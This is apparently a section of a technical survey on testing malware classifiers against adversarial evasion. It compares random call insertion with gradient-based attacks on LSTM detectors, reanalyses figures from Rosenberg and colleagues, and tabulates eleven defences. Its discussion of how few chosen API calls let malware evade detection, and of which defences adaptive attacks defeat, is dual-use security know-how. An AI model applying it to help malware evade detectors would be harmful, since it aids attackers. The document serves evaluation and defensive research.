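This might be where "10,000 times" came from. Scaling up the convolutional network's 0.0005% in the same way gives 0.005%, and 50% divided by 0.005% is 10,000. A misplaced zero would explain the figure just as well.

Both LSTM rows imply about 1.7 inserted calls per trace. Each flagged window needs at least one insertion, so 1.7 calls can cover at most 1.7 flagged windows in a typical trace. This is possible, because a detector might flag only the one or two places where a program does something plainly malicious, and a single well-chosen call might be enough to hide each one. Still, 1.7 calls is surprisingly few for malware with 71 windows, let alone 714.

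Other figures in the 2017 table cannot be right if the attacked traces average 100,000 calls. Every successful attack inserts at least one call, so the average overhead would have to be at least 0.001%. Variation in trace length could only raise the average, because short traces add more to it than long ones take away. Four classifiers fall below this minimum: the convolutional network at 0.0005%, a support vector machine and logistic regression at 0.0007%, and a random forest at 0.0009%. The percentages would still be too low if they were multiplied by ten and the length divided by ten. Perhaps the attacked traces were much longer than average, or Rosenberg and colleagues divided by the wrong length.

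The query count is also too low for the printed algorithm, which queries the detector on every window. The 18 or so queries left over after training the substitute would not cover even 71 windows. The experiments may have attacked only part of each trace and then divided by the length of the whole trace, or the count may leave out the first check of each window. The papers do not give enough information to tell, because they omit the number of flagged windows per trace, the number of insertions per flagged window, and the lengths of the traces that the attack changed.

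The 50% and the 0.0017% have different denominators. The 50% is almost certainly a share of a window, and the study divided it by the 0.0017%, which is a share of a trace. If a typical trace has at most 1.7 flagged windows, random insertion with a cap of 93 can add about 158 calls to them. That is 0.16% of a trace of 100,000 calls, or 1.6% of a trace of 10,000. To lengthen a whole trace by 50%, random insertion would have to fill about half the windows of the lengthened trace to the cap. The insertions might cause the detector to flag some new windows, but probably not nearly that many.

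On the same flagged window, random insertion adds at most 93 calls and the gradient attack adds at least one, so the ratio cannot exceed 93, far below 10,000. If each trace had one flagged window, random insertion would add about 70 calls on average and the gradient attack about 1.7, a ratio of roughly 40. This figure is a guess, but it is a much better estimate than 10,000.

The main comparison table of the 2018 paper seems to mix denominators in the same way. It lists an overhead of 22.22% for the benign-like batch attack on the LSTM and 0.017% for the gradient attack. Elsewhere the paper gives the overhead of its own attacks as "about 30%, or 40 API calls per window", so the 22.22% is probably a share of a window and the 0.017% a share of the whole trace. The listed percentages differ by a factor of about 1,300, but if each trace had one flagged window, the attacks would add about 31 and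 1.7 calls, which differ by a factor of 18.

The original point is partly right, since random insertion adds far more to a flagged window than the gradient attack and evades detection much less often. But the 2019 study also concludes that malware cannot escape "simply by adding more perturbations", and the ratio does not support this, whatever its true value. The random attack stopped at 93 insertions, so its results do not show how well 150 would work. The 2018 paper mentions that higher caps made its attacks more effective, and Digregorio and colleagues found the same for random insertion.

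### Targeted attacks that change a fifth of the sequence

Targeted attacks also do not always have an overhead of only one or two calls per trace. *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* reports that four targeted attacks changed between 18.5% and 23.4% of the sequence. The tests used two public data sets, one of Linux system calls and one of calls made by Android apps.

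The paper's own attack only inserts calls. It uses the gradient of a substitute model to choose the position and a second model, trained by trial and error, to choose the call. It changed 18.5% of the sequence on the Linux data and 21.1% on the Android data. For a 140-call window, 18.5% would be about 26 calls. In a separate comparison with other insertion attacks, its success rates averaged 67.5% and 59.3% on the two data sets.

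This figure may be so much larger than 1.7 for several reasons. The researchers cut the traces into fixed windows, so they are presumably dividing by the length of a window. Their formula averages over all attacks, not just the successful ones, and a third or more of the attacks failed. They also allow only insertions that respect the logical order of calls, which leaves fewer good choices at each step. For example, a program may not close a file before reading it. The paper does not report perturbation size separately for successes and failures, so we cannot tell how much each of these contributes.

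The other three attacks in that comparison replace or delete calls. The perturbation rate counts a replaced call and an inserted call equally, although a replacement removes a call the program needed. A rate of 20% with replacements is arguably a larger change than 20% with insertions, so the paper's own attack deserves some credit for using insertions.

Attacks on text provide another example of a larger perturbation. The 2017 gradient attack by Rosenberg and colleagues succeeded on every film review they tried, but it had to add an average of 11.25 words per review. They report 51.25 words for the earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues, whose own paper reported about 9. Rosenberg's attack adds words while Papernot's replaces them, and the two papers may have used reviews of different lengths, so it would be unwise to read much into the ratios between these figures.

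### Why limit insertions at all

Researchers who attack image classifiers keep the change small so that nobody notices it. No one reads through a trace of thousands or millions of calls, but Rosenberg and colleagues, in the 2019 study as in 2018, give two reasons for an attacker to limit the number of added calls.

The first is delay. Extra calls slow malware down, and malware usually aims to do its damage before anyone stops it. Ransomware, for instance, often encrypts the most important files first, so that the harm is done even if the user switches the computer off. This argument is sensible, but it does not imply any particular cap. A program that makes all its important calls in the first second would lose little if it took two seconds instead. The argument also does not apply to files that a classifier examines without running them. As Nasr and colleagues point out, changing 100 bytes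 of a file is not inherently more obvious than changing 10, and bytes inside a web page's hidden comments do not affect how the page looks.

The other reason is that too many calls would make the program behave abnormally, and a separate system that monitors processor use or looks for strange sequences of calls might catch it. *A Practical Adversarial Attack* also warns that numerous insertions could raise suspicion. The number of calls is only a rough guide to the risk of detection. One defence in the 2019 study raises the alarm if it finds even one run of five calls that appears in attacked traces and never in benign ones. One inserted call can create up to five new runs of that length. A small attack that inserts an unusual call could therefore set off this defence, while a much larger one that imitates ordinary software might not.

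A cap on perturbation size is a proxy for the drawbacks of larger perturbations, which researchers seldom measure directly. It is still useful because, without one, an attack could replace nearly everything in a window and the evasion rate would mean very little. But the choice between 70 and 93 calls is a convention, so a result that holds at only one of these caps is weak.

### Evasion rate against a common cap

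A better comparison than the ratio of perturbation sizes is to give both attacks the same size limit and measure their evasion rates over a range of limits. *Learning to Look Benign* did something close to this for import lists, adding exactly the same number of functions with every method, from 5 to 50 in steps of five.

For attacks that insert one call at a time and stop at the first success, a single run at the highest cap is enough to draw the whole curve. Let *s* be the number of insertions at which a file first evades detection, with *s* infinite if it never does. The evasion rate at cap *b* is then

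$$E(b)=\frac{\text{number of files with } s\le b}{\text{number of files attacked}}.$$

If a trace has several flagged windows and the cap applies to each one, *s* is the largest number of insertions any one window needed. The shortcut does not work for attacks that add calls in batches whose size depends on the cap, so the tester has to run those attacks again at each cap.

In the earlier example of ten imaginary files, random insertion succeeded after 8, 40 and 85 insertions. Suppose a gradient attack on the same files needed one insertion for four files, two insertions for three files, three insertions for two files and four insertions for the last file.

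| Cap per window | Random insertion | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 50 | 20% | 100% |
| 93 | 30% | 100% |

Every row has a denominator of ten, so failures stay in the comparison. In the table, random insertion is still improving at the highest cap, which a single percentage would not show.

The number of insertions is worth reporting next to the curve, separately for successes and failures. The gradient attack here used an average of two insertions and never failed. Random insertion used 44 when it succeeded and 93 when it failed. Across all files, the median is a safer summary than the average. Most of the random attempts failed, so the median number of insertions needed for evasion is "more than 93", which is clearly a lower bound.

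The 2019 study already includes one fair comparison of this kind, between the two attacks on the undefended LSTM at the same cap. That comparison does not depend on the claim about 10,000 times more calls, but it does not include the rates at lower caps, where the gap might be even wider.

It also leaves out queries, since the study assumes that the attacker can make an unlimited number. Equal query limits could change the result considerably. The random attacks in the 2018 paper ran within a limit of 200 queries per file. An attacker who had to train a substitute within the same limit could double the 70 starting traces only once. Rosenberg and colleagues mention that smaller training sets made the gradient attack worse, but not by how much, so it is unclear which attack would work better at that limit. An attacker who already had the detector's own gradient would not need to train a substitute,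 so the limit would matter much less.

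## What a low evasion rate under random insertion shows

The undefended LSTM still caught about 77% of traces after random insertion and almost none after the gradient attack. Both results can be right because a random insertion test only estimates how often a random edit fools the classifier. The classifier is not robust to a targeted attack if any allowed edit fools it, even if such edits are rare.

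### How often, and whether at all

An attacker could produce many versions of a single malicious window under the cap, and the classifier labels some of them benign. Random insertion samples these versions, and the evasion rate is an estimate of how common the benign-labelled ones are. A targeted attacker needs only one benign-labelled version and has information that helps to find it.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both properties for image classifiers. Let *E* be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, *p* the distribution of clean images and *q* the distribution of noisy ones. Let *d*(*x*, *E*) be the distance from an image *x* to the nearest member of *E*. Then

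$$\text{corruption robustness}=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim q}[x\notin E],\qquad \text{adversarial robustness}=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim p}[d(x,E)>\epsilon].$$

Corruption robustness depends on how much of the noise lands in *E*, while adversarial robustness depends only on the distance to the nearest point of *E*, even if the region around that point is very small.

For the LSTM, one insertion into a window means choosing one of 140 positions and one of 314 call types, which gives 43,960 choices. A developer can try them all to find out whether any single insertion evades the classifier. Two insertions give about 1.9 billion choices and eight give about 10³⁷, so nobody can try them all. Even with one insertion, if exactly one of the 43,960 choices evades the classifier, 1,000 random draws will miss it about 98% of the time, and the tester will report an evasion rate of zero.

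If a random insertion evades the classifier, at least one evading version of that sequence exists under the insertion rules. The random evasion rate, about 23% for the undefended LSTM, is therefore a lower limit on what the best attack could achieve under the same rules. It is not an upper limit, because one failed draw doesn't rule out other insertions that would succeed.

### "Simply by adding more perturbations"

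In the 2019 defence study, Rosenberg and colleagues used the random attack to answer the objection that an attacker whose altered malware had been caught could just keep adding calls. They concluded from the attack's low evasion rate that such samples "cannot evade detection simply by adding more perturbations".

This holds for random calls, up to the cap of 93 insertions per window, but not for chosen calls. The gradient attack got 99.99% of traces past the same detector under the same cap, so at least 77% of the traces evaded the detector with chosen calls but not with random ones.

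The experiment also started from the wrong malware, because the random attack adds noise to the original. To answer the objection, a tester would take the altered malware that the detector had caught and add more calls chosen with the gradient. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed part of this problem, remarking that the random attack is ineffective even when the detector has no defence. Stopping it is therefore little evidence that a defence works, or that it works better than another.

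### A toy window with a score of 3

The gap is easier to calculate in a simplified example. Suppose a window has a malicious score of 3 and the classifier flags it if the score is above 0. Each inserted token shifts the score by an amount that depends only on its type, and the shifts add up. Across all types, the shifts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best type for the attacker lowers the score by 0.4.

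An attacker who knows the best type needs eight insertions, because 3/0.4 is 7.5. With 93 random insertions, the total shift has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 × √93, or about 0.96. Using the normal approximation, the chance that the score falls below 0 is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-3}{0.1\sqrt{93}}\right)=\Phi(-3.11)\approx 0.093\%,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Checking the label after every insertion can at most double this, to about 0.2%. The true figure is nearer 0.15%, because the score moves in jumps.

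Chosen shifts all go the same way, so their total grows in proportion to their number, while random shifts mostly cancel out and their typical total grows only with the square root of their number. With 314 token types, 93 random draws include the best token at least once about 26% of the time, but eight or more times only about once in a billion runs.

If the average shift is −0.03 instead of 0, with the same spread and best token, the 93 random tokens lower the score by 2.79 on average. Random insertion then succeeds about 41% of the time (about 45% with a check after each insertion), more than 400 times as often as with an average shift of 0. The targeted attack still takes eight tokens.

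The targeted result can also change while the random one stays almost the same. Suppose 288 of the 314 types lower the score by 0.03 and the other 26 raise it by about 0.33. The mean is still 0 and the standard deviation is still 0.1, but even 93 copies of the best token lower the score by only 2.79, so no attack can succeed under the cap. A tester who tried 1,000 such windows would see no evasions. Against the original classifier, which eight tokens defeat, the same tester should expect about one evasion and would see none 39% of the time.

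| Average shift | Best token's shift | Evasion with 93 random tokens | Chosen tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.09% | 8 |
| −0.03 | −0.4 | 41% | 8 |
| +0.03 | −0.4 | about one in a billion | 8 |
| 0 | −0.03 | 0% | more than 93 |

In this model, the random test measures the score's average drift and spread, while the targeted attack measures the best single choice. The two can be related in a real classifier, but a tester can't assume they are.

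Drift also makes it risky to extrapolate from one cap to another, even for random calls. With an average shift of −0.03, random insertion succeeds 1.7% of the time with 50 tokens, 41% with 93 and 71% with 120. A tester who stopped at 50 could reasonably but wrongly conclude that adding more random tokens was pointless. Digregorio and colleagues saw a similar acceleration in their experiments.

Real windows probably have drift, because 93 random insertions push out about half of the original calls. If those calls made the window look malicious, its score will move towards the score the classifier gives random calls. The evasion rate under random insertion may therefore depend largely on how the classifier labels random calls.

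### A network that random edits fool half the time

Random edits can fool a real classifier fairly often. In the 2017 experiments by Rosenberg and colleagues, random edits fooled the undefended feed-forward network 50.29% of the time.

The LSTM had a much lower evasion rate under random insertion, about 23%, but the gradient attack succeeded on it more often than on the feed-forward network (99.99% against 95.66%) and needed only about a third as many added calls. A developer who used random insertion to choose between these two models would choose the one that the gradient attack defeats more easily.

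The comparison is imperfect. The LSTM's random figure comes from the 2019 study, and the algorithm printed in the 2017 paper has no cap, so it is unclear when the random version stopped. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe the edits only as "randomly modifying APIs", which might include more than insertion. But they report that random changes were significantly less effective than the gradient attack against every classifier they tested.

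The feed-forward network may be weak partly because it has a separate weight for each call type in each position. When an insertion shifts the later calls by one place, the network applies weights to them that it learned for different positions. An LSTM uses the same weights at every step, so a shift should disturb it less. This explanation is a guess, and nobody seems to have separated the effect of the shift from that of the inserted calls.

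### The square root of the dimension

Random changes are also weak for a more general, geometric reason. Suppose an input consists of *d* numbers and lies at distance *r* from a flat decision boundary. The shortest step across is perpendicular to the boundary and has length *r*. When *d* is large, a random step is almost parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√*d* of its length leads towards it. A random step must therefore be roughly √*d* times longer to get across, or about 100 times longer for an input of 10,000 numbers.

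In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved this relation for linear classifiers and measured it on one that separates handwritten 4s from 5s, with each image scaled to length 1. On average, a well-chosen perturbation of length 0.08 was enough to flip the label. Random noise could reach a length of 0.97 before more than 1% of draws flipped it. The ratio of about 12 is within the range their theorem gives for images of 784 pixels, roughly 9 to 30.

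Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries and to attacks that are only partly random. Their attacker receives a random subspace with *m* dimensions and finds the smallest perturbation within it that changes the label. If *r*\* is the smallest perturbation overall and *r*\*ₛ the smallest in the subspace, then with high probability

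$$\lVert r^{*}_{S}\rVert_2\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\lVert r^{*}\rVert_2 .$$

Purely random noise is the case *m* = 1, where the approximation is rough. With the theorem's error parameter set to 0.05, the guaranteed range for two classes is 0.31√*d* to 33√*d*, and the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 70%. For a flat boundary, the median is about 1.5√*d*.

The partly random cases are more worrying for a defender. If *m* is 1% of *d*, the attacker needs a perturbation only 10 times the minimum size, however large *d* is. Fawzi and colleagues describe such noise as mostly random and only mildly adversarial. The gradient attack on the LSTM is loosely similar because it picks the position at random and chooses only the call type.

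They tested the formula on four image networks with 1,000 images each. For subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension, the average perturbation was within 10% of the prediction. They did not measure single random directions, so the results support the general pattern better than the exact factor of √*d* for pure noise.

### What a low error rate in noise implies about the nearest error

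For a linear classifier, the link between the two kinds of robustness is exact. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each input number causes errors at a rate μ, then the nearest error lies at a distance of

$$d(x,E)=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford and colleagues consider an image with 3,072 numbers and noise with σ = 0.1. A typical noisy copy lies at a distance of 5.54 from the original. If the classifier gets 1% of these copies wrong, its nearest error is at a distance of 0.23, more than 20 times closer.

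Lowering the error rate under noise does little to move the nearest error farther away. Reducing the rate from 1% to one in a million increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.48. For the nearest error to be as far away as the noise, the error rate would have to be about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹, which is too low for any test to measure.

Ford and colleagues found that several image classifiers came close to this relation even though they are not linear. In one case, they added noise with a typical length of 31.4 to a photograph of a panda, and the network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies for a miniature poodle. An attack aimed at the same wrong label needed a perturbation of length only 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded with one of length 0.024.

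They take this as a reason for researchers to measure both kinds of robustness, because improving one tends to improve the other. That is reasonable for images and Gaussian noise, but a low error rate still doesn't guarantee that errors are far away. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the general theorem they use, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) for any classifier. Frequent errors in noise therefore prove that errors are close by, but rare errors only raise the upper limit, and the nearest error can be much closer.

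### Why the theorem carries over to tokens only loosely

The square-root result assumes that inputs are continuous, that straight-line distance measures the size of a change, and that noise is equally likely to point in any direction. The 2016 version also assumes a smooth boundary that bends very little over the distances involved. Token sequences meet none of these conditions well.

In a window of 140 one-hot calls, the largest possible change is only about 12 times the smallest. Replacing one call changes two entries by 1 each, a distance of √2, and replacing all 140 gives a distance of √280. The square root of the window's 43,960 entries, about 210, therefore cannot be the ratio between the sizes of the random and chosen changes needed to fool the detector. If it were, random edits could never fool the detector, and they fool it on 23% of traces.

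Distance also isn't proportional to the number of edits. In a one-hot window, doubling the distance takes four times as many replacements. Insertions are even harder to measure this way, because a single insertion can change most of the window.

The assumption about direction matters most. Noise that is equally likely to point in any direction has no drift, but random calls may push the score one way more often than the other. Shifts from random tokens still partly cancel, as they do for noise, and the toy model depends on this. In that model, random insertion needs about 900 tokens before its typical total shift reaches 3, which is 120 times the 7.5 that the attacker needs with the best token. That ratio depends on the score and the tokens' effects, not on the dimension. With a drift of −0.03 per token, 100 random tokens are enough on average, and the ratio drops to about 13.

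### How repeated draws add up

A low success rate per draw is reassuring only if the attacker has few draws. If each draw succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* draws is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In the original toy window, a draw of 93 tokens succeeds 0.093% of the time, so an attacker who makes 1,000 independent draws has about a 61% chance of at least one success.

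Rosenberg and colleagues argue in the 2019 study that a defence can be valuable without stopping every attack. They say that an attacker who wants to infect a target with one specific piece of malware must spend a lot of time making another if the detector catches it. They consider it less realistic that an attacker would have many pieces of malware and need only one to get through. Random insertion makes the two cases harder to distinguish, because one program and 1,000 random seeds give 1,000 variants. The attacker still has to find out which variant works, but query limits do not prevent this if the attacker has a copy of the model.

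For a whole test set, the average rate is not enough, as with the five runs of the 2019 study. The tester has to do the calculation file by file:

$$\text{share evading at least once}=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right],$$

where *F* is the number of files and *pᵢ* is the success rate per draw for file *i*. Three imaginary test sets, all with an average rate of 23%, come apart quickly.

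| Independent draws per file | 23% of files always evade, the rest never | 20% always evade, the rest 3.75% of the time | Every file evades 23% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 10 | 23% | 45% | 93% |
| 100 | 23% | 98% | nearly 100% |

In the middle column, most files are still detected after one draw, but almost all have evaded detection after 100. Repeated random variation also raises the success rate of attacks on language models, although Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes earlier reports that this rate follows a power law in the number of attempts.

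### When no draw succeeds

A tester may make many draws and see no evasions at all. The evasion rate is then 0%, but the true rate need not be. Suppose *n* independent draws on one file all fail. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate per draw that is still plausible solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 failures, the upper bound is about 0.3%.

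Even at 0.3% per draw, an attacker with another 1,000 draws would succeed 95% of the time. To show that the attacker's overall chance is below 5%, the tester would need about 58 times as many failed draws as the attacker can make, or about 58,000 draws for a single file against an attacker with 1,000.

If a tester instead makes one draw on each of 3,000 files and none evades detection, the average evasion rate across files is probably below 0.1%. That result is still compatible with one file in 1,000 evading detection on every draw.

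The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester drew from. A thousand failed evasion attempts with uniformly drawn calls do not bound the success rate of calls drawn from benign-like traces, which evaded the LSTM about twice as often in the 2018 experiments. They do not bound the success rate of a gradient attack either. If one sequence in 10³⁷ evades detection, the 3/*n* bound will be correct for any number of draws a tester could make, but a targeted attacker might still find that sequence in eight steps.

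### A classifier that calls noise malicious

A classifier can also pass a random perturbation test for a bad reason. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless, as Fawzi and colleagues mention in their 2015 paper.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) saw something close to this in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*. They tested MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a file's raw bytes, by corrupting a growing share of those bytes at random. The noise changes existing bytes rather than inserting new ones. It would presumably break most programs, so the experiment is a stress test of the classifier, not a realistic attack.

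The undefended network's accuracy fell from 98.70% on clean files to 65.54% with 40% of the bytes corrupted, but its recall on malware rose from 99.26% to 100%. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 49% of the test files were malware, and we can use this to calculate how many benign files the network flagged.

| Bytes corrupted | Malware missed | Benign files flagged (calculated) |
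|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 0.34% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 0.17% | 16% |
| 30% | 0.04% | 38% |
| 40% | 0% | 68% |

The network was losing its ability to tell the two classes apart, though someone who looked only at malware would conclude that noise made it safer. Giri and colleagues describe its behaviour at 40% as "near-total malware predictions", which is a little strong because, judging from the figures, it flagged about 84% of all files.

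The defended model would also rank below the undefended one on evasion rate. Giri and colleagues trained a second MalConv on noisy data and classified each file by a vote over its predictions on several noisy copies. With 40% of the bytes corrupted, the defended model missed 0.44% of the malware, while the undefended network missed none. But the defended model flagged only about 10% of benign files, compared with 68% for the undefended network, and its accuracy was 94.76%.

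Noise does not push every classifier towards "malicious". The same researchers tested a decision-tree model that uses 2,381 features of each file instead of raw bytes. When they added noise to 40% of its feature groups, it missed about 13% of the malware and flagged only about 6.5% of benign files. The type of noise was different, so the two models can't be compared directly. But a test on malware alone would have made the raw-byte model look perfect and the decision-tree model look weak, mainly because of the label each tends to give to damaged input.

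The third row of the toy table shows the same effect. With an average shift of +0.03, random insertion almost never succeeds, but inserting eight chosen tokens still does. The same average shift would turn a benign window with a score of −3 "malicious" about 41% of the time after 93 random insertions.

### Perturbing benign inputs too

The remedy is to apply the same random edits to benign inputs as a control and count how many the classifier flags. If malware recall stays high and few benign inputs change label, the classifier can still distinguish the classes despite the noise. If it labels both kinds of input malicious, the high recall is little evidence that it can distinguish them. Giri and colleagues could detect this problem because they also corrupted benign files. The gap between the share of malware flagged and the share of benign files flagged fell from 97 percentage points on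 clean files to 32 at the highest noise level.

Rosenberg and colleagues left this control out of the 2019 study because, they explain, altering a benign program so that a detector calls it malicious makes no sense in real life. This is mostly fair as a claim about attackers, but the control helps interpret the malware result even if no one would want to carry out such an attack. The study measures false positives only on unaltered traces, so a defence that flagged anything unfamiliar could combine a normal false positive rate with excellent recall under random insertion.

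The usual procedure stops when the classifier labels a malicious window benign. A benign window should already have that label, so the tester should instead insert a fixed number of tokens into both kinds of window and check the label once at the end. The tokens should come from the same distribution for both, and the benign windows should be ones that the classifier labelled correctly before insertion.

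For whole traces, the tester should also alter the same number of windows in each class, because one flagged window is enough to flag a trace. Suppose random insertion makes the classifier flag a benign window 5% of the time. If the tester altered one window per trace, the detector would flag 5% of benign traces. If the tester altered all 71 windows, it would flag about 97%, assuming the windows are independent. Altering only the flagged windows of malware but every window of benign software would therefore make the classifier look far worse than it is.

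Fixed pairs of numbers can still hide a lopsided classifier, and Fawzi and colleagues found an example in 2015. They did not report noise robustness for support vector machines with a radial kernel, because these often assign small pockets of the input space to one class and everything else to the other. Noise may never change the label of an input in the larger class, however much is added. A malware detector that recognises a few familiar kinds of benign behaviour and flags everything else would divide its inputs this way. Reporting each class separately would reveal the imbalance, which a single accuracy figure might miss.

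Ordinary programs do not contain dozens of random calls, so a detector can reasonably flag a trace full of them as suspicious. This will stop an attacker who inserts calls at random, but it offers little protection against one who inserts calls that look ordinary.

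## Eleven malware defences under random and targeted attacks

In their 2019 study, Rosenberg and colleagues ran random insertion and three gradient attacks against eleven defended versions of the LSTM. The defences that do best against random insertion mostly do not do best against an attacker who chooses the calls, and the reason differs from one defence to another.

### The data and the attacks

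The researchers used the same collection of 250,000 malicious and 250,000 benign programs as in 2017, about 400,000 of which remained after filtering. They took the labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 60 security products. A file counted as malicious if at least 15 products flagged it and as benign if none did. They dropped files flagged by between 1 and 14 products, which probably made the two classes easier to separate than they are in practice. On the other hand, a fifth of the malware families appeared only in the test set, and the test files were six months newer than the training files.

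The study gives two accuracies for the undefended LSTM: 91.81% in the table of defences and 98.26%, repeated from 2017, in an appendix. The detector misses about 15% of unaltered malware at the lower accuracy and about 3% at the higher one. Rosenberg and colleagues had already reported the 99.99% evasion rate for the more accurate model in 2017, so it is unclear whether they measured it again on the less accurate one.

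All four attacks only insert calls, up to 93 per window. Random insertion and the substitute-model attack work as described earlier. The white-box attack follows the gradient of the undefended LSTM and apparently ignores the defence. The study does not state this directly, but it describes the adaptive attack on adversarial training as the white-box attack run on the retrained classifier. If the ordinary white-box attack were also run on the retrained classifier, the two attacks would be the same, but their results differ widely. For the adaptive column, the researchers tried several attacks designed against the defences and reported the one that left the lowest recall.

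### How the defences work

Sequence squeezing, the study's own proposal, merges call types that programs use in similar contexts, such as two versions of the same request, until 157 of the 314 types remain. The LSTM scores the input before and after merging, and the defence raises an alarm if the scores differ by more than 0.18, the largest difference in the training set. For example, an input that scored 0.20 before merging and 0.85 after would raise the alarm, while one that scored 0.40 and 0.45 would pass as benign if the cut-off for malware is 0.5.

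The sequence GAN defence uses two generative adversarial networks, which are models trained to imitate a set of examples. One produces 200 benign-like sequences and the other 200 malware-like ones. The defence then gives the input the label that the LSTM assigns to the closest of these 400 sequences. The nearest neighbour defence is a simpler version that uses the closest real trace in the training set.

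Each ensemble averages the scores of nine LSTMs. In the regular ensemble, the LSTMs differ only through the randomness of training. In the bagging ensemble, each trains on its own random sample of the data. In the subsequence ensemble, each receives a stretch of 140 calls that starts ten calls after the previous LSTM's. The bagging subsequence ensemble uses both random samples and shifted stretches. The two adversarial ensembles are a regular and a subsequence ensemble trained on data in which attacked traces replace 14,000 of the 27,000 malicious traces.

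Adversarial training makes the same replacement for a single LSTM. Adversarial signatures are runs of five calls that appear in the defender's collection of attacked traces but in no benign trace, and one match is enough to flag a trace. The length of five is a compromise, because runs of four wrongly flagged 0.5% of the test set and runs of six lost 15% of adversarial recall.

### Adversarial recall for every defence

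The study leaves the undefended row blank, so the values for it below are 100% minus the evasion rates from the first section. The other figures are adversarial recall as published, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on unaltered traces.

| Defence | Random insertion | Substitute model | White-box | Best adaptive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.03% | 0.01% | 0% | – | 91.81% |
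| Sequence squeezing | 99.14% | 48.57% | 86.96% | 38.76% | 90.81% |
| Sequence GAN | 97.35% | 57.38% | 50.49% | 13.18% | 64.55% |
| Nearest neighbour | 40.56% | 56.12% | 88.78% | 11.68% | 87.85% |
| Regular ensemble | 84.54% | 73.00% | 47.91% | 19.65% | 92.59% |
| Subsequence ensemble | 85.55% | 56.79% | 86.27% | 22.72% | 92.27% |
| Bagging ensemble | 87.29% | 73.01% | 47.90% | 18.23% | 92.65% |
| Bagging subsequence ensemble | 79.00% | 56.78% | 86.26% | 24.15% | 90.54% |
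| Adversarial ensemble | 99.57% | 73.02% | 47.92% | 21.17% | 92.97% |
| Adversarial subsequence ensemble | 99.34% | 56.79% | 86.27% | 27.19% | 92.21% |
| Adversarial signatures | 99.78% | 75.38% | 75.36% | 11.65% | 91.81% |
| Adversarial training | 99.09% | 12.39% | 48.32% | 11.16% | 91.81% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that all the defences are adequately robust to random insertion. The undefended LSTM already detects 77.03% of these traces, so a defence can raise the detection rate by at most 23 points. The bagging subsequence ensemble raises it by two points, and nearest neighbour lowers it by 36.

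Five defences score between 99.09% and 99.78% on the random test. The same five score between 11.16% and 38.76% against the best adaptive attack. Adversarial signatures rank first on the random test but second to last against the adaptive attack.

### Defences that learn from attacked traces

With adversarial training, the LSTM detects 99.09% of traces after random insertion, 12.39% after the substitute-model attack and 11.16% after the best adaptive attack. It was trained on thousands of malicious traces containing calls that do not fit their surroundings. Random insertion adds dozens of such calls to a window, while a successful gradient attack may add only one or two. The LSTM may have learned to treat a large number of misplaced calls as a sign of malware without becoming much better at handling a few well-chosen ones.

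Adversarial training's low recall against the substitute-model attack is still surprising, because the training set included traces from that attack. If the attacker trained a new substitute on the retrained LSTM, the inserted calls would be new to the LSTM, which would help explain the low recall. The study does not report whether this happened. An earlier version describes all 14,000 training examples as coming from the substitute-model attack, while a later version divides them equally between that attack and the white-box one. Both versions report the same results for adversarial training.

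With adversarial signatures, the detection rate falls from 99.78% under random insertion to 11.65% under the adaptive attack. Random insertion is easier to detect because each inserted call is another chance of a match, and 93 calls can create hundreds of new runs. The undefended LSTM missed 22.97% of the randomly altered traces, and the signatures caught about 99% of those. They caught about 75% after the two ordinary gradient attacks, which leave far fewer new runs to match.

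Some matches may have nothing to do with inserted calls. The formula for finding signatures compares attacked malware with benign software, so it can also select runs that belong to the original malware, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge. The defence is therefore partly an ordinary list of malware signatures. Such a list can be useful, but the recall figures do not show which kind of match raised the alarm.

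An attacker who knows that the defence looks for particular runs can avoid creating them. The defender's list covers runs from past attacks, and 314 call types allow about three trillion different runs of five calls. Random insertion is not designed to avoid the listed runs, so it cannot show how well the defence would work against an attacker who avoids them.

### Nearest neighbour

Nearest neighbour catches 88.78% of traces after the white-box attack but only 40.56% after random insertion, which is worse than having no defence. Both results follow from its use of distance. A gradient attack usually changes little, so the closest training trace is still malicious. Random insertion can replace about half of a window, and the researchers suggest that this makes the closest trace more likely to be benign.

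This explanation depends on the traces being repetitive. The distance compares calls position by position, so a single early insertion could change almost the entire window. But if a program repeats the same few calls, many shifted calls will match the ones they replace, and the distance will stay small.

Nearest neighbour's 88.78% is probably close to the best it could do. Its accuracy and false positive rate imply that it catches about 77% of unaltered malware, compared with about 85% for the LSTM. Even without an attack, it could therefore catch at most 91% of the malware that the LSTM catches. The white-box attack seems to have barely affected it, which is unsurprising because the attack was aimed at a different model.

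The adaptive attack reduces recall to 11.68%. To get past this defence, an attacker has to move the input closer to benign traces, and a cap of 93 insertions allows plenty of movement. Random insertion does some of this by accident. The random test exposed a real weakness here, although a developer who looked only at the white-box result would have ranked nearest neighbour first.

### The sequence GAN's low accuracy

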